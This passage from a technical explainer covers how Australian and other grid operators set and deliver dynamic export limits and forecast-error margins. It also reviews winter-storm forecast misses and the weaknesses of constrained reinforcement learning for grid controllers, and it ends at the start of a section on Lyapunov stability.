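The company had few measurements from its low-voltage streets, so its engineers modelled some typical networks and assigned each remaining transformer to a category. Overvoltage, rather than the thermal ratings of equipment, caused all the network-related reductions in the trial, so the quality of the limits depended on how well volts were converted to kilowatts. *Allocation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Radial Distribution Networks* (2026) finds that calculated envelopes change significantly with the power-flow model and with whether voltage or heat is the binding limit. Geth, in *Dynamic operating envelopes*, adds that very few deployments model the low-voltage network explicitly and that poor network data may bias the limits. Because an envelope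 is an estimate, the operator of a site with a lot at stake should ask what margin it contains.

AusNet, the Victorian partner in the trial, used smart-meter records instead. It recalculated its envelopes weekly and sent 24 hourly limits each night. This needs less computing, but the limits lag if customers change their habits.

Some proposed methods ask households to report their expected imports or exports and then set limits no higher than that. If the afternoon is sunnier than forecast, the household has to waste power that the network could have carried. *Prosumer-Centric Flexible Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Low-Voltage Distribution Networks* (2026) instead calculates an upper and a lower limit, tries to keep the reported value between them, and validates this method on a modified Australian network model. The network's limits should depend on what it can carry rather than on a learning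 controller's guess about its own output.

The limits reach devices through CSIP-AUS, Australia's version of an international communication standard. The network company's server publishes a schedule, and the inverter fetches it directly, through an on-site gateway, or through the manufacturer's cloud service. The default is to check for new limits every five minutes, according to the *CSIP-AUS Explainer* (2025) from the DER Integration API Technical Working Group, the industry group that wrote CSIP-AUS.

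A price-driven controller adds a second set of instructions, which somebody has to combine with the network's limits. SA Power Networks' *MAS Trial Report* (2026) compares three ways of doing this for retailers that pay customers to cut solar output when wholesale prices are negative. The network can send its envelope to the retailer's or aggregator's platform, which combines it with its own signal. Both signals can go separately to the site or the device vendor's cloud. The retailer can also send its signal to the network company, which combines the two and passes on the result. The tighter limit should apply in every case, but in the first arrangement a fault in the retailer's software could discard the network's limit before it reached the house. The other two avoid this weakness.

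Envelopes are now in routine use. SA Power Networks (2025) reported 27,000 approvals for flexible exports, which 95% of customers chose over a fixed limit. Flexible exports are due to become the default for eligible solar systems in Endeavour Energy's area in November 2026 (Endeavour Energy, *Flexible exports*). Most of this experience comes from solar inverters that only obey a limit, so it is good evidence about delivering limits to devices but much weaker evidence about how a learning controller behaves within those limits.

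### Do devices obey?

In the South Australian trial, devices kept to their limits in more than 99.97% of five-minute intervals, but the limits rarely restricted anything. If the limits were binding about 0.6% of the time and devices broke them 0.03% of the time, the breaches could amount to 5% of the intervals when limits were binding. The figures also came from the devices' own monitoring, and devices could communicate only 89.3% of the time during daylight, partly because some inverters shut down in weak light.

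AusNet's customers provided a harder test because their limits were below their inverters' capacity about 75% of the time. They exceeded their limits in 1.4% of intervals, or 0.04% if one faulty installation is excluded. These figures come from only about thirty customers.

A test in Queensland went much worse. *Learnings from CSIP-AUS Testing for Dynamic Connections* (Bletchly, 2025) reports that Energy Queensland changed or cancelled customers' limits over 15 minutes on 21 August 2024 and read the results from smart meters. Only 57% of the communicating sites with dynamic limits were exporting at or below the limit, compared with 24% of sites that should have had dynamic limits but had never registered with the server.

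Customers don't always comply with fixed limits either. Five network companies gave the AER highly uncertain estimates of the share who do, ranging from 11% to 96%. Non-compliance often occurs because an installer has configured the inverter wrongly. SA Power Networks' *Consumer Energy Resource Compliance for Small-Embedded Generation 2026* reports that compliance at small sites has risen from about 40% to 90% since 2022, after a programme that included registration and testing. At flexible sites, the test checks that the device is online and follows its limits before the installer leaves. Anyone commissioning a learning controller can run a similar test by sending the equipment a limit that should restrict its operation and checking the response on an independent meter.

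### When the signal stops

The CSIP-AUS rules require a device to store at least 24 scheduled limits. If the device loses contact, it follows them in order and then moves to a default limit at a standard rate of about 17% of its rated power a minute. A 10 kW system would take about five minutes to come down from 10 kW to a default of 1.5 kW. The DER Integration API Technical Working Group warns against dropping to the default immediately, because a fleet of devices doing this could cause large swings in power. It also advises network companies to let each schedule move gradually towards the default near its end, when the forecast behind it is oldest.

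Energy Queensland found equipment that did none of this. Bletchly reports that in its laboratory, a system that lost its internet connection had no stored schedule and dropped instantly to its minimum export limit. When the gateway box became unreachable, the inverter went to 0 kW, although the customer was entitled to at least 1.5 kW under the agreement. Manufacturers must now pass tests covering loss of communication and ramp rates.

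The software that calculates the limits can also fail. During the South Australian trial, a wrong weather reading briefly stopped it on 23 December. Limits already issued ran out about an hour later, and sites without a manual override fell back to 1.5 kW. This hardly mattered in a small trial, but if 27,000 homes were each exporting 10 kW and all fell to 1.5 kW, the grid would lose about 230 MW, or 15% of South Australia's average demand. For routine operation, SA Power Networks decided to extend the time a site waits for new limits before falling back from 30 minutes to four hours. This makes an unnecessary mass reduction less likely, but leaves devices following old information for longer.

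The right default for a device that loses contact depends on who would be harmed by the wrong one. A solar inverter cuts its exports to protect the neighbours' voltage. Britain's rules for electric-vehicle chargers require a charger that goes offline to remain able to charge, so that a broken router does not strand the driver.

### Many devices, one signal

A shared price can make home batteries all respond at once, as the faulty update did in the earlier example of 100,000 batteries, even when every controller is working as intended. If the price turns negative at noon and 20,000 batteries of 5 kW each switch from full discharge to full charge, their net demand rises by 200 MW in seconds, although each battery stays within its permitted range.

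The controllers can all start charging at once without communicating or coming from the same company. Each learns from much the same price history that it pays to charge when the price is negative. Each also assumes that it cannot affect the price, which is true for a single battery but not when 20,000 respond together. If their charging pushes the price back up, they may all stop at once, and the power can swing back and forth. Ordinary timers set to a cheap night rate cause the same initial jump without any machine learning.

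In Britain, the UK government's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require each charger to apply a random delay of up to 600 seconds whenever it would start charging or change its rate. Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, with the maximum adjustable remotely. Owners can cancel the delay, and it does not apply when something else has already added an equivalent one or while the charger is providing certain response services to the grid. The same regulations require pre-set charging hours outside the weekday peaks, the later of which ends at 10 pm. Without the random delay, these pre-set hours could help create a jump in demand at that time.

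If 40,000 chargers drawing 7 kW each started at once, demand would rise by 280 MW immediately. Spreading the starts evenly over ten minutes cuts this to 28 MW a minute, and over thirty minutes to about 9 MW a minute. Power stations and grid batteries can follow a slower rise much more easily, but demand still ends up 280 MW higher. Even with the thirty-minute spread, a street transformer that can supply ten chargers but has thirty connected to it will be overloaded after about ten minutes.

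For that, the devices need a shared cap. *Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* (2026) gives a simple form of one. The method first calculates the largest export the network could accept from each site, and adds these up to a total D. It then requires that

sum of the sites' final limits ≤ β × D

where β is a number between 0 and 1. If a hundred homes could together export 500 kW and β is 0.8, their final limits may add up to no more than 400 kW, and no home may exceed its own maximum. The unused 100 kW is a margin for the group.

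A cap on the total does not limit how fast the total changes, so the fleet also needs a combined ramp limit. If each of the 20,000 batteries changed by at most 17% of its rating a minute, the 200 MW swing would take about twelve minutes. A company can set such limits for its own batteries, but when several companies' fleets respond to the same price, only the network or system operator sees the total, so that operator has to set the limits.

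An operator can also regain control of a fleet with a central instruction. When the power link between South Australia and Victoria failed in November 2022, SA Power Networks used its manual override to set the trial sites' export limits to zero on three days, and their output fell as intended.

### Limits that are too tight or too loose

Doubling the forecast margin in the battery example to 3 MW would cut the largest charging setpoint from 4 to 2.5 MW. Assuming that charging is also 95% efficient, filling the battery from its 14.5 MWh floor to 36 MWh would take about nine hours instead of under six, and the owner could miss much of a cheap night rate. Removing both margins would raise the largest setpoint to 6 MW. If the load were then 2 MW higher than the controller's estimate, the transformer would carry 22 MW, a 10% overload. It would probably withstand many such hours, though it would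 age faster, but if its protection tripped, all the local customers could lose their supply.

Owners will naturally press for wider ranges, because a tight limit costs them a little money every day, which they will notice, while a loose one costs nothing on most days. When a loose limit fails, however, neighbours share the losses, which is a good reason for someone other than the owner to check the margins.

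The think tank IEEFA estimated that households outside South Australia lost A$35 million in 2023 because delays to flexible exports kept tight limits on their rooftop solar, and that the total would reach A$211 million over the next three years, Renew Economy reported. New Zealand's regulator, the Electricity Authority, says in *Shift to 10kW export limits* that a blanket 5 kW limit is likely "unnecessarily low for many parts of the network".

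A tight limit can also block a response the grid needs. ARENA's *Analysis of the VPP dynamic network constraint management* describes a trial by Tesla and SA Power Networks, from July 2019 to December 2020, of varying limits on a virtual power plant, a fleet of home batteries run as one, at 1,000 homes. When grid frequency fell on 2 March 2020, the batteries had to raise their output quickly. *Advanced VPP grid integration*, a presentation by the national market operator, AEMO, shows that a fixed 1.5 kW limit would have severely restricted all three example sites. The trial used five-minute averages to measure compliance so that batteries could briefly exceed their limits in such an emergency. Every limit therefore needs a stated averaging period, which should be short where the equipment reacts quickly.

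Loose limits cause losses too, though these are harder to see. South Australia's old fixed limit of 5 kW per phase allowed more solar exports than some local networks could handle. When the voltage gets too high, inverters cut their own output, and homes at the far end of the line usually lose output first. The AER reports that about 35% of South Australian customers with measured voltages experienced overvoltage in 2022–23, excluding an emergency in which the network company deliberately raised voltages. These customers lost exports that their limits allowed.

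Limits also become too loose or too strict as the network changes. SA Power Networks' *Solar Flexible Exports* warns customers that their export capacity will probably fall gradually as more homes join, and sharply for a small group. *Export limits eased for big rooftop PV systems* (Hill, 2026) reports that operators of Australia's biggest isolated grid have eased strict export limits on big rooftop systems because batteries now absorb some of the midday surplus. A battery owner who fixed a permitted range a few years ago could now be giving up income unnecessarily, or relying on capacity that the neighbours have since used up.

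## Allowing for forecast errors

The battery's 4 MW charging limit is based on a forecast that local customers will use 14 MW. If they use 17 MW, charging at 4 MW overloads the transformer. A range check will still pass the command to charge at 4 MW, because the check uses the same wrong forecast as the controller.

A wrong forecast can cause trouble across a whole grid in the same way. An operator that expects demand of 100,000 MW might have 105,000 MW of generation ready. If demand reaches 108,000 MW, supply falls 3,000 MW short even if every power station follows its instructions.

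A forecast error can leave a battery empty when people need it most. If the forecast shows a short evening peak, the controller may sell energy all afternoon until the battery reaches its 14.5 MWh floor. The battery can then deliver the promised 10 MW for an hour, but will have nothing left if the peak lasts three hours.

On a transmission line, a forecast error may create a risk of overload that no meter shows. The N-1 criterion limits the combined flow on the two parallel lines to 1,000 MW. Suppose the operator schedules 380 MW from ordinary power stations and expects 600 MW from a wind farm. If the wind farm produces 750 MW instead, the lines together carry 1,130 MW, and losing one would overload the other by 13%.

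### What an average score hides

Take the error in each interval as the actual value minus the forecast, so that a positive error means the forecast was too low. People usually judge forecasts by the *average error*, which ignores the direction of each miss:

mean absolute error = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) ÷ n

A common variant divides each error by the actual value and reports a percentage. *Bias* is the average error with signs kept, which shows whether the forecasts run low or high overall. The *error in the tail* is the size of the largest errors, for example the level exceeded in only 1% of hours.

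In its *Monthly Operational Overview January 2026* (2026), ERCOT tracks the average error of its day-ahead forecast of net load, meaning demand minus wind and solar output, against a goal of 4,000 MW. If a forecast missed by 2,000 MW in 734 of January's 744 hours and by 15,000 MW in the other ten, its average error would be about 2,200 MW, well within the goal, even though the ten large misses could have caused blackouts.

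Alison Silverstein, a consultant who used to work for Texas and federal regulators, told S&P Global (2023) that "what matters is not the mean but the misses". Anyone buying a forecast should ask for the largest misses, with their dates, and ask what each percentage is a percentage of. S&P Global's article puts one of PJM's misses at 8%, but it also reports a forecast of 127,000 MW and actual demand of 140,500 MW, which is a miss of nearly 10% of actual demand or nearly 11% of the forecast.

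A steady forecast bias is easy to correct, but some bias is deliberate. FactSet points out that grid operators have an incentive to forecast high load, since spare capacity is better than a shortfall. The bias then acts as a hidden safety margin, and an engineer who corrects it removes that protection. Overestimating local load is safe when charging a battery, because it leaves less room to charge, but it can be unsafe when discharging at a site with an export limit, because customers will absorb less of the battery's output than forecast.

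### Setting a margin from past errors

PJM describes a simple method in *Real-Time Net-Load Uncertainty Quantification*. It collects past percentage changes in its load, wind and solar forecasts, sorts each set from smallest to largest, and picks the value 95% of the way up, which is the 951st in a set of 1,000.

The way to combine several such values depends on how the forecast errors are related. Suppose the 95% values for load, wind and solar are 1,000, 800 and 600 MW. Adding them gives 2,400 MW, which is right if all three forecasts tend to go wrong together. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the combined value is the square root of the summed squares, about 1,410 MW. Assuming independence is risky on the days that matter, because a storm that brings cold, ice and thick cloud can push all three forecasts the wrong way at once.

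The battery's owner needs only the load errors, and only the positive ones can overload the transformer during charging. Suppose the value 97.5% of the way up the sorted list is 1.5 MW, and the owner uses it as the forecast margin. A day has 288 five-minute intervals, so even if the margin works exactly as designed, the load will exceed the forecast by more than 1.5 MW in 2.5% of them, or about seven a day.

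Whether that is acceptable depends on the equipment. Most of these misses will be small enough for the separate 0.5 MW measurement margin to cover, and a transformer can usually tolerate a brief overload. But if exceeding a limit trips a relay within seconds, that limit needs a much higher percentage.

The past errors used to set a margin have to come from forecasts like the ones the controller will use. A forecast for the next five minutes has much smaller errors than one for tomorrow, so a margin based on the first would be too small for the second. Developers also sometimes test a demand model on recorded temperatures. In service the model will receive forecast temperatures, which can be badly wrong, so its errors will be larger than in the test.

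### When a cold spell doubles the errors

If the load forecast errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, a 1.5 MW margin that covers 97.5% of them implies a standard deviation of about 0.77 MW. The table shows how the same margin performs in a cold spell. Its last column gives the number of intervals in which charging at the 4 MW limit would overload the transformer, assuming accurate meters.

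| Conditions | Standard deviation | Intervals a day with load over 1.5 MW above forecast | Intervals a day with load over 2 MW above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.77 MW | 7 | 1 |
| Cold spell doubles the errors | 1.53 MW | 47 | 28 |
| Errors double and the forecast also runs 0.75 MW low | 1.53 MW | 90 | 60 |

Doubling the errors raises misses nearly sevenfold because the margin sits much closer to the middle of the curve. The last row is probably the most realistic, since colder weather than expected pushes demand in one direction. Restoring the original coverage in the second row would take a margin of 3 MW.

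The misses also come in runs, because whatever makes the forecast wrong at six o'clock, such as a bad temperature forecast or a closed factory, is usually still there at five past. If the misses were independent, the chance that seven given five-minute intervals in a row would all exceed the margin would be 0.025 to the seventh power, or about six in a trillion. An engineer who relied on that figure would wrongly dismiss a 35-minute overload as impossible.

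Winter Storm Elliott, in December 2022, shows how long forecast errors can last. Demand normally drops at night, but PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Overview* (2023) reports that the overnight low on Christmas Eve was about 40,000 MW above the next highest for that date since 2012. A forecast based on an ordinary night would have been too low for many hours, with no period of low demand in which to recharge batteries or let transformers cool.

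Forecast errors also cluster across sites. Fifty batteries that use the same weather forecast will exceed their margins in the same hours, so an operator can't rely on the others to compensate when one exceeds its margin.

One remedy is to widen the margin before bad weather arrives. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Stakeholder Session* (2023) recommends evaluating triggers that would raise its reserves in extreme or unusual weather. A battery owner could similarly adopt a written rule that doubles the margin whenever the forecast temperature is lower than any in the past three winters. The rule costs little because it rarely applies.

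### Quantile forecasts

A fixed margin is the same on a calm spring night as on a stormy evening. A *quantile forecast* predicts a level that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. For the battery, a 97.5% quantile forecast might put the load at 14.6 MW on the calm night and 16.8 MW on the stormy evening. The owner uses that figure in the charging formula in place of the forecast and its margin.

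Engineers train such a model with a lopsided penalty. If q is the predicted level and y the actual load, then at 97.5%:

penalty = 0.975 × (y − q) when the load is above q

penalty = 0.025 × (q − y) when the load is below q

The training loss penalizes an outcome above q 39 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. Training therefore raises q until only about 2.5% of the training outcomes lie above it.

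California's grid operator adopted a method of this kind in February 2023. *Review of the Mosaic Quantile Regression* (Jeong, 2023) describes how the method relates extreme values of past net-load uncertainty to the forecasts of load, solar and wind. The operator uses the result to decide how much flexible generation to buy. The method is a conventional statistical one, not a neural network, and has a formula people can read.

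A quantile forecast is *calibrated* if outcomes exceed it at the expected rate, which is 2.5% of the time for a 97.5% forecast. Misses are simple to count, but a total for the year can hide poor coverage on particular days. Suppose the load exceeds a 97.5% forecast in five of the 288 five-minute intervals on each of 350 ordinary days, and in fifty on each of fifteen very cold days. Coverage over the year is 97.6%, with 2,500 misses in 105,120 intervals, but coverage on the cold days is only 83%. A reviewer should ask for separate counts for the coldest days, the hottest days and the days with the largest changes in wind.

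There will never be many such days. A week of record cold contains 2,016 five-minute intervals, but they all come from one storm, with one set of weather forecast errors and one set of school closures. The model can therefore learn much less from them than from 2,016 independent observations.

### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* corrects a forecast's margin by using errors from a period that the model did not train on. For the battery, it could work like this:

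1. Set aside 999 past intervals and subtract the forecast from the actual load in each.
2. Sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 975th and add it to the next forecast.

In general, with n past errors sorted from smallest to largest, the margin is error number (n + 1) × coverage, rounded up. With 999 past errors, the next error brings the total to 1,000. If the order in which the errors occurred carries no information, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Only 25 of those places are above the 975th old error, so the chance of exceeding the margin is 2.5%.

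The argument holds even if the forecast errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor, though a poor model gets a wide margin. This makes the method attractive for a neural network that nobody can inspect.

But the order of the errors does carry information when conditions change. If the 999 intervals come from a mild November, their errors don't reliably predict those in a January freeze, and the 2.5% guarantee no longer holds. Even in stable conditions, the guarantee holds only on average, not for each kind of day separately, which is the same defect as in the yearly count above.

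Adaptive versions adjust the margin as results come in. A simple one uses

new margin = old margin + step × (miss − 0.025)

where "miss" is 1 if the load exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not. With a step of 0.1 MW, each miss widens the margin by 0.0975 MW and every other interval narrows it by 0.0025 MW. Widening the margin from 1.5 to 3 MW takes at least sixteen misses, so the battery would go through 80 minutes of trouble before it had the margin it needed at the start. Meanwhile, a single day without a miss would shrink the margin by 0.72 MW. An adaptive margin therefore needs a fixed minimum, and the minimum has to come from someone's judgment about bad weather.

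### Cold-weather failures, 2021 to 2026

A bad demand forecast was the smaller problem in the Texas blackouts of February 2021. ERCOT's seasonal study had put an extreme winter peak at about 67,200 MW, and ERCOT later estimated that demand would have reached about 76,800 MW if nobody had lost power. The study was conventional scenario planning done months ahead, so its error is not evidence against learned models.

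The larger error was in supply. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (FERC and NERC, 2021) reports that generation outages in ERCOT averaged 34,000 MW for more than two days. Operators in Texas and neighbouring states had to cut off 23,418 MW of customer demand, the largest such cut in US history. A perfect demand forecast would not have prevented the cuts. A margin for demand errors offers little protection without another for power stations that fail in the same cold.

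More detailed forecast figures exist for December 2022 and January 2026. The December 2022 figures come from S&P Global, except PJM's forecast for Christmas Eve, which *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance* (Sotkiewicz) dates to early the previous morning. The January 2026 figures come from PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), ERCOT (2026) and Micek (2026) for MISO, the operator in the central United States.

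| Operator and date | Forecast peak | Actual | Miss, as a share of actual demand | What the accounts say about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, 22 Dec 2022 | 67,775 MW | 73,658 MW | 8% low | Vendor software, type not stated |
| MISO, 23 Dec 2022 | 100,033 MW | 105,916 MW | About 5.5% low | Trained on historical data, type not stated |
| PJM, 23 Dec 2022 | 127,000 MW | About 140,500 MW | Nearly 10% low | An algorithm that relied on past conditions, type not stated |
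| PJM, 24 Dec 2022, 8 am | 119,745 MW | About 131,000 MW | 8.6% low | As above |
| ERCOT, 26 Jan 2026 | About 84,500 MW | About 75,600 MW | 12% high | Not stated |
| MISO, 26 Jan 2026 | About 110,400 MW | No more than 105,000 MW | At least 5% high | Not stated for demand |
| PJM, 27 Jan 2026 | 147,347 MW | Under 140,000 MW | At least 5% high | Not stated |

The last column reflects a weakness in the whole record. Operators seldom say whether a forecast came from a neural network, a conventional regression or a mixture, so we can't tell from these cases which kind fails more often. The distinction may matter less than vendors suggest, because a regression and a neural network fitted to the same ten mild winters both lack data on severe ones.

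PJM told S&P Global after Elliott that its model "had never seen the conditions that occurred on Dec. 23". Temperatures in some areas fell by 29°F in twelve hours, just before a holiday weekend. MISO looked through its December records and found no day with temperatures close to those expected. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central plains, used a mixture of two vendors' systems and its own, and its forecasts of peak demand were off by 9%. It suspected that its models had lowered the forecasts to account for snow and ice that never came.

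PJM avoided blackouts, but it had to use emergency procedures and ask the public to save electricity, the American Public Power Association reported. Its reserves also depended on forecasts. Companies that pay customers to cut consumption had told PJM they could deliver 4,336 MW of reductions on 23 December and 7,400 MW the next day, but they delivered 1,100 and 2,400 MW, according to Utility Dive. Because a promised reserve is a forecast of somebody's behaviour, it should have its own margin for error.

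#### An upgrade just before the storm

ERCOT blamed its December 2022 forecast error on an upgrade to its main forecasting software that had gone live on 6 December, sixteen days before the peak in the table. The upgrade was meant to improve forecasts of extreme weather, but ERCOT said it also subtracted the usual holiday drop in demand twice. The vendor, Itron, denied that the software was at fault and said ERCOT hadn't had time to test the enhancements thoroughly.

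ERCOT noticed the problem before the storm and relied on other forecasts instead. But its backup system, from General Electric, could use only one provider's weather forecast, and an ERCOT forecaster later said its errors were larger than Itron's would have been. ERCOT was right to drop the suspect forecast, but the replacement was also bad. Operators should test backup models on extreme weather too, and they should not change the main model at the start of the season when its errors do the most harm.

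#### January 2026

Winter Storm Fern produced large misses in the other direction. PJM's forecast for 27 January seems reasonable in hindsight. It started from the previous winter's record of about 144,000 MW and added about 2,000 MW each for demand growth and colder weather. But the temperature, adjusted for wind, was 6°F warmer than the forecast made five days earlier. The weather forecasts stayed too cold all week, even a day ahead, and the gap was still 5°F on 30 January.

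Closed schools and offices lowered demand further. PJM has to publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 pm, but schools announce closures between 10 pm and 5 am, before the morning peak at 7 to 9 am. No day-ahead demand model, learned or conventional, can use those announcements. PJM adds that remote work has made closures more common, so data from past storms will understate their effect.

The forecast error cost money but did not harm reliability. Gas suppliers sell fuel for the weekend in advance, so by 9 am on Friday 23 January PJM had to commit gas plants to run until Tuesday morning. It could not easily undo those commitments when the forecast changed.

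ERCOT's case is harder to interpret. Its 84,500 MW forecast assumed that no customers would cut back, but many did. ERCOT later estimated reductions of about 4,200 MW by oil and gas operations, 4,100 MW by cryptocurrency miners and nearly 700 MW by other large users. Adding these back gives 84,558 MW, almost exactly the forecast. But two days after the peak, in *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), ERCOT had attributed the low demand to closures and to cloud cover that kept parts of Texas warmer than expected. Both would have lowered demand in addition to the cuts by large users, so either the estimated cuts are too high or the original forecast was too low.

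Large customers can now shift demand by several thousand megawatts in response to prices and warnings, so a forecast of tight supply in the morning may help prevent it. A learning controller trained on such data could learn to treat warnings as usually false and stop saving energy for them.

MISO's forecasts were too low and then too high within three days. On Saturday 24 January, before the high forecast in the table, MISO declared an emergency after what RTO Insider's *MISO Details Pricing Issues, Slow Market Solves During Winter Max Gen Emergency* (2026) describes as under-forecast demand. Generator outages and weak wind contributed. MISO called on customers to cut about 2,000 MW and bought emergency power from PJM. A margin that protects only against low forecasts would have been right that day but expensive on Monday, when the forecast was too high.

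### Wind and solar errors

Spaeth (2025) lists icing, fog and Saharan dust among the causes of systematic errors in wind and solar forecasts, and says that errors often occur in rare or unique events that statistical methods cannot learn. Spaeth also notes that many electricity traders act on forecast updates automatically, with people only supervising. If those traders use similar forecasts, unnoticed fog can lead many of them to make the same wrong trade.

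Ice stopped about 13,500 MW of installed wind capacity in Texas during Fern, but the loss of output was smaller because the wind was also weak. This shows why a margin should not simply be the sum of the worst cases for each cause.

In *Solar forecasts impact energy prices*, the forecasting company Solcast describes a German case from 2024. The transmission operators' day-ahead forecast predicted about 30 GW of solar output, but actual output peaked at close to 23 GW. Intraday prices then rose far above the day-ahead level. Solcast sells a competing forecast and doesn't identify the type of model behind the official one. It also says the official forecast underestimated solar, although its own figures show the opposite, so anyone using a case like this to set a margin should first check the direction of the error.

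Astronomers can time a solar eclipse to the second, but the drop in solar output is harder to forecast because few forecasting models have data from an eclipse and clouds affect how much is lost. For the eclipse of August 2026, the British operator, NESO, estimated a loss of roughly 300 to 1,100 MW, OpenWeather (2026) reported. An operator with this range can hold reserves for a loss of 1,100 MW, whereas a single estimate of 700 MW would not have shown that such a loss was possible.

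### Have learned forecasts done better?

The best evidence from routine operation comes from MISO, which uses machine learning to predict how large the errors in its other forecasts might be. *Dynamic reserve data driven and market based uncertainty management for grid operations* (2026) describes how the system combines errors in load, wind and solar forecasts with generator outages, changes in trade with neighbours and limits on transmission. MISO then sets its reserves to match the predicted risk. Wang writes in *MISO Uncertainty Management* that one of these reserves uses plants that can respond within thirty minutes to cover uncertainty between thirty minutes and three hours ahead.

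The paper reports that the system has given operators a better picture of risk and made power station scheduling more efficient. Campbell says in *Operationalizing Uncertainty* that the model performed well during Winter Storm Enzo in January 2025. A year later, after Winter Storm Fern, MISO's *Missouri Public Service Commission Update* (2026) listed the uncertainty model among the things that needed improvement.

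MISO's wind farms averaged 15.4 GW during Storm Enzo but only 3.1 GW during Storm Fern, so success in one cold spell was weak evidence of success in the next. The emergency on 24 January began half an hour after midnight, and MISO also concluded that it should check every hour of the day instead of planning around the peak hour.

Evans, Kalair and colleagues (2022) built proof-of-concept models for Britain's grid operator to recommend reserve levels from changing data such as wind forecasts. The existing method set reserves by time of day and week, using past forecast errors and an adjustment for expected renewable output. In 2025, ERCOT still calculated its reserve needs once a year, and acknowledged that this could sometimes underestimate them. It listed warnings of likely net-load forecast errors as a possible future use of machine learning.

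*Machine learning derived dynamic operating reserve requirements in high renewable power systems* (2023) tested neural networks against existing ways of estimating forecast errors. The networks' estimates compared favourably, and the resulting reserves were usually smaller, which saves fuel in most hours. A buyer of such a system also needs to know whether its reserves were large enough in the worst twenty hours, which can't be determined from average fuel savings.

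The clearest accuracy figures come from Enverus, which sells forecasts. It reports that its day-ahead forecasts for PJM had an average error of 1.83% from 26 to 30 January 2026, compared with 3.89% for PJM's own. The period includes extreme weather, which many vendors' figures do not. But Enverus chose the five days afterwards, and PJM's forecasts ran high that week, so any forecast that ran lower would have looked good. Enverus was also one of the suppliers behind the Southwest Power Pool's 9% forecast error in December 2022, though nobody has published its share of that error.

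Better weather forecasts would have helped PJM more than a better demand model. Learned weather models have improved quickly, and the European weather centre, ECMWF, has run one alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. The learned model does better on many average scores. But when Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared several learned models with ECMWF's physics-based one in 2025, the physics-based model was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and the learned models tended to predict milder extremes than those that occurred. Newer learned models may do better, but a utility should see a model's results on record cold before reducing any margin.

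The same caution applies to general-purpose time-series models, which developers train on many unrelated series and then apply to a utility's demand with little or no further training. Such broad training doesn't ensure that a model can predict one town's demand at −20 °C. To check, the utility should remove whole storms from the training data and test the model on them. If it removed only random hours, the model would still have trained on the hours just before and after each one, and would score far better on the test than in the next storm.

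## Training and testing the controller before it is connected

Old records are a much poorer test of a controller than of a demand forecast. A forecast has no effect on the past storms an engineer tests it on, but a controller's commands change the voltages, flows and stored energy that it has to deal with next. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that trial-and-error training has to take place in a simulator, and that the French transmission operator, RTE, built an open-source one called Grid2Op for the purpose.

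### Putting limits into training

A fixed penalty for breaking a limit leaves the designer guessing how large to make it. The usual alternative, the *constrained Markov decision process*, sets a budget for violations. Training looks for the policy that will

maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

while keeping the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … at or below d

The rewards r and the discount γ are the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The cost c measures any violation at each step, such as the megawatts above a transformer's rating, and d is the budget.

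Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark designed with grid operators, describe the common way of solving this. It merges the two lines into one objective with a multiplier, λ:

maximise expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

The multiplier, λ, is the penalty for a violation. Suppose a battery earns €30 by overloading the transformer by 1 MW for five minutes. If λ is €20, the overload still earns €10 after the penalty, so the policy learns to do it. The measured overload then exceeds the allowed amount, so the training program raises λ. Once λ passes €30, the overload loses money and the policy should learn to avoid it. If the measured overload falls below the allowed amount, the program lowers λ again, though never below zero.

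The budget's weakness is that it limits only an expected value, which is an average. For the 20 MW transformer in the earlier example, the daily total is the sum of the megawatts of overload in each five-minute interval, ignoring the discount, and the budget is 0.2 a day. One policy overloads the transformer by 0.2 MW for one interval every day. Another causes no overload on 99 days out of 100, but on the hundredth, a cold evening with 20 MW of local load, it charges the battery at 10 MW for ten minutes. The transformer then carries 30 MW for two intervals, so that day's total is 20, which averages 0.2 a day over the 100 days and also meets the budget.

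Both policies meet the budget exactly, but the first causes a 1% overload that nobody would notice, while the second could trip the protection and cut off every customer on the transformer three or four times a year.

The choice of cost can make this better or worse. If the designer counts only the intervals with an overload, the first policy scores 1 a day and the second 0.02, so the dangerous policy looks fifty times safer. Squaring each overload gives 0.04 and 2 a day, which correctly ranks the second policy as more dangerous. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from counts: the share of network points outside the voltage band and the share of lines above their limits. A line at 101% of its limit therefore adds as much as a line at 200%.

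Discounting also reduces the weight given to future violations. With γ at 0.99 and five-minute steps, an overload eight hours from now counts 38% as much as an immediate one, so a policy may accept an overload in the evening in exchange for higher rewards in the morning.

One possible remedy is to set the budget to zero, as Marchesini and colleagues do for lost demand and for parts of the grid splitting off. A policy whose true expected cost is zero would never break the limit. But the training program has to estimate that cost from sample runs, and a violation that happens once in ten thousand runs will usually be missing from them. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes this as a general problem, in which a program can learn less from violations as they become rarer. It adds that training with a multiplier can be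 unstable.

The grid results so far are discouraging. Marchesini and colleagues tried the multiplier with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on a simulated grid of just 14 substations. The constrained version failed to control the grid effectively and often exceeded its violation budget. Its overloads were worse than those of versions trained without constraints, probably because the constrained problem was harder to optimise. A vendor who says that a controller "was trained with safety constraints" is describing the training objective, so a buyer still needs to see how often the finished controller broke its limits in tests.

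### Stability by construction

A stronger approach restricts the controller's mathematical form so that training can only produce a stable controller. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity resembling energy that is zero at the desired operating point and positive everywhere else. If the function's value keeps falling, the system settles at that point.

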